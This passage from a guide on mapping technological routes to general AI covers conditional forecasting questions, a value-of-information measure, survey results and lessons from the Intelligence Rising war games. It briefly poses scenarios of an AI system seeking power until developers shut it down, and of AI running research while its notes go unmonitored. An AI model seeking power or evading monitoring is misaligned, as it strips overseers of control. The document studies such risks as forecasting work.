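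The last row has the same numbers as the second but different routes. A regulator who looked only at the date might still be watching for AI that runs research while nobody monitored the notes.

The makers also need to ask for new dates at each review. If B still didn't exist at the start of 2034, the old range would imply that it must arrive within 12 months, only because somebody once ended the range at 2035.

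Deleted boxes should go into a log with the date and the reason, because a route can reopen. For example, governments might lift their block on C. A yearly review is a reasonable minimum, with an extra one whenever something happens that is on the list of events that would remove a box or an arrow.

### Turning arrows into questions

If A helps to bring about C, the arrival of A should change people's forecasts of what follows. A pair of conditional questions can test whether it does. On the four-box map, the pair might be "If A exists by the end of 2028, what is the chance of general AI by the start of 2031?" and "If A doesn't exist by the end of 2028, what is that chance?" The answers depend on whether C also requires A.

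| | C does not require A | C requires A |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of G if A exists by the end of 2028 | 75% | 75% |
| Chance of G if it does not | 58% | 25% |

A forecaster who answers 75 and 55 percent is reasoning as if there were no arrow from A to C, even if their map shows one. If A is still missing at the end of 2028 but general AI arrives by the start of 2031, that result is evidence for the map without the arrow, which makes it more than twice as likely as the other map does.

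One result is weak evidence, so a map needs many such pairs. Only one of the two conditions can come true, so nobody can score the answer for the other. Forecasters may also expect A and general AI to arrive together because both depend on investment. Their two answers would then differ even if A contributed nothing.

Some organisations already publish questions of a simpler kind. The Foresight Institute wrote two detailed scenarios, one about powerful but controllable AI tools and one about decentralised, defensive technology. With Metaculus, it turned the milestones in these scenarios into public forecasting questions and offered $5,000 in prizes for the best comments. The prizes make sense because a mapmaker needs to know why forecasters doubt a milestone as well as how much.

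### Finding the most informative questions

McCaslin and colleagues developed conditional trees to find events that would change people's minds. Their final question was whether AI would reduce the human population to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. A mapping team could use the same method to study the arrival of general AI.

Each interview lasted about an hour. The interviewer asked the expert to estimate the final risk, then to name events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by a date such as 2030 and would raise that estimate the most. The expert chose the best one and gave a new estimate assuming it had happened. They then repeated this for later dates. The researchers wrote the precise wording of the questions. They offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. They found that people tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events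 when more ordinary and more likely ones would have been more useful.

To measure how informative a question is, McCaslin and colleagues combine the chance of each answer with how far it would move the forecast:

value = P(c) × D(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U|not c), P(U))

where D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Here U is the final outcome, c is the event, and D measures how far a new estimate p is from the old estimate q. The score is the result divided by the value of learning for certain whether U will happen. A score of 100 percent would mean that learning whether c happens removes all uncertainty about U. A shocking event usually scores low if it is almost impossible.

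If U on the four-box map is general AI by the start of 2031, whether C exists by the end of 2028 scores 21 percent, and whether A exists by then scores only 2 percent. Adding an arrow to show that C also requires A raises A's score to 15 percent, so whether A is worth watching closely depends on whether that arrow belongs on the map.

These are some of the scores from the real study:

| Event | By | Superforecasters | Experts |
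|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does not noticeably reduce the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI cuts many people off from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
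| Spending on AI is high, but safety is neglected and experts find it very difficult | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No system is both generally capable and, by several tests, safely aligned with human aims | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The first two events ranked highest among the superforecasters largely because of one person's strong opinion in each case. For the second event, one of eight people had a score of 25 percent, and the other seven averaged about 0.5 percent. None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

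The clearest result is that, among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. McCaslin and colleagues point out that those websites don't try to find questions of this kind, and that their own method takes a great deal of work. The comparison also relied on only seven or eight superforecasters, and the scores measure how much people *expect* to change their minds. The researchers could begin to check those expectations when the 2030 questions resolve.

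People's estimates can change just because they think more carefully. When seven of the superforecasters later considered all 16 combinations of four events, their average estimate of the final risk was 0.94 percent, compared with 0.25 percent for the group in the main survey. Two of them had raised their estimates about fourfold, though months of AI news may also have influenced them. A mapping team should therefore ask experts for their estimates again after they have worked through the combinations.

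McCaslin and colleagues have posted the final question on Metaculus, along with four of the most informative events, each as a conditional pair, so anyone can add a forecast.

### Role-play as a stress test

Players who want to win a game may look for moves that experts drawing a map together would not think of. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played over almost 200 hours between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, but the five held at conferences had 20 to 60. Teams represented governments and technology companies, usually American and Chinese. Each turn, a team chose two policy actions and divided its research effort, and it could keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, often by rolling dice.

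Several outcomes recurred, and a mapmaker could make room for each of them.

| What happened in the games | What a map might need |
|---|---|
| Teams stole rivals' AI models or research secrets | A way to get a technology without developing it |
| A team that was about to lose the race attacked the leader | Events that can close a route just before it is complete |
| Several teams reached the most advanced AI on the final turn | A separate end box for each developer |
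| Teams secretly broke agreements to slow down | Routes that are officially closed but still in use |
| China seized Taiwan's chip factories, in about a third of the most recent games | One box for chip supply that affects every route |

No team delayed the release of its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. This is worrying, but players may take more risks in a game than they would in reality. Outcomes were better when states cooperated or players paused development early.

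The games can show that a move is possible and that intelligent people find it tempting, but not how likely it is. Some of the results came from the rules. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early, and governments, unsurprisingly, usually fell behind. Most players were European or American, including those who played Chinese leaders, and many came from groups already concerned about AI risk. The three facilitators also helped design the game and write the study, and they filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

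A mapping team could use its own map as the game's technology tree and write down every move that has no place on it. The four-box map, for instance, has no place for a player stealing the model that runs a rival's research. This omission is serious for a reader who wants to know who will have general AI, though not for one who only wants to know when it will first exist.

### Common failures

| Failure | Symptom | Remedy |
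|---|---|---|
| Everything links to everything | Removing almost any arrow leaves the routes and dates unchanged | Keep an arrow only if someone can explain how it works and what would change without it |
| Every route passes through the organiser's field | Deleting one favourite box closes the whole map | Ask people from a rival field to draw a route that avoids it |
| Boxes are too vague to date | Experts disagree about whether the technology already exists | Add a test that an outsider could carry out, or divide the box |
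| Nobody ever removes a box | Each new version is larger than the last | Require a reason to keep each box at every review |

The first failure becomes more likely as a map grows. Four boxes allow 12 arrows, but 20 boxes allow 380, and participants can defend nearly all of them by saying that progress in one area helps another.

A favourite box may be correct. Every route might need better chips, even if a chip maker organised the workshop. But the claim is more believable if people with no stake in chips have tried and failed to find a route that doesn't need them to improve.

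### Whether to publish

A detailed map could speed up the race to general AI. If it showed convincingly that only one technology was missing, every developer would know where to spend its money. A map of bottlenecks could also show a hostile government what to steal or sabotage. Gruetzemacher thought that detailed planning maps, which would combine the technology with political and economic events, might be too sensitive to release. Gruetzemacher and Paradice were much less worried about releasing maps of the technical routes, as their proposal for a wiki shows.

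The argument for publishing a map based on public information is that the leading AI companies would probably learn little from it, while governments and the public could learn a lot. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude from the games that states will keep struggling with the effects of the last generation of AI unless they slow progress or prepare for the next one. The Foresight Institute published its scenarios partly to widen the range of futures people consider, since most discussion concentrates on a few. A published map could similarly widen the range of routes to artificial general intelligence that people consider.

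This argument is weaker for developers who are behind. A smaller company or a government without a leading laboratory might learn a lot from a map that the leaders would find obvious.

A secret map is harder to correct because outsiders can't find errors in what they can't see. A group that keeps its map confidential could retain a box for years simply because it favours it. A sensible compromise is to publish the boxes, the arrows and the events that would remove them, but withhold unpublished technical methods and specific security weaknesses. That rule would allow publication of the four-box map, but not of a note explaining an undisclosed way to achieve B.
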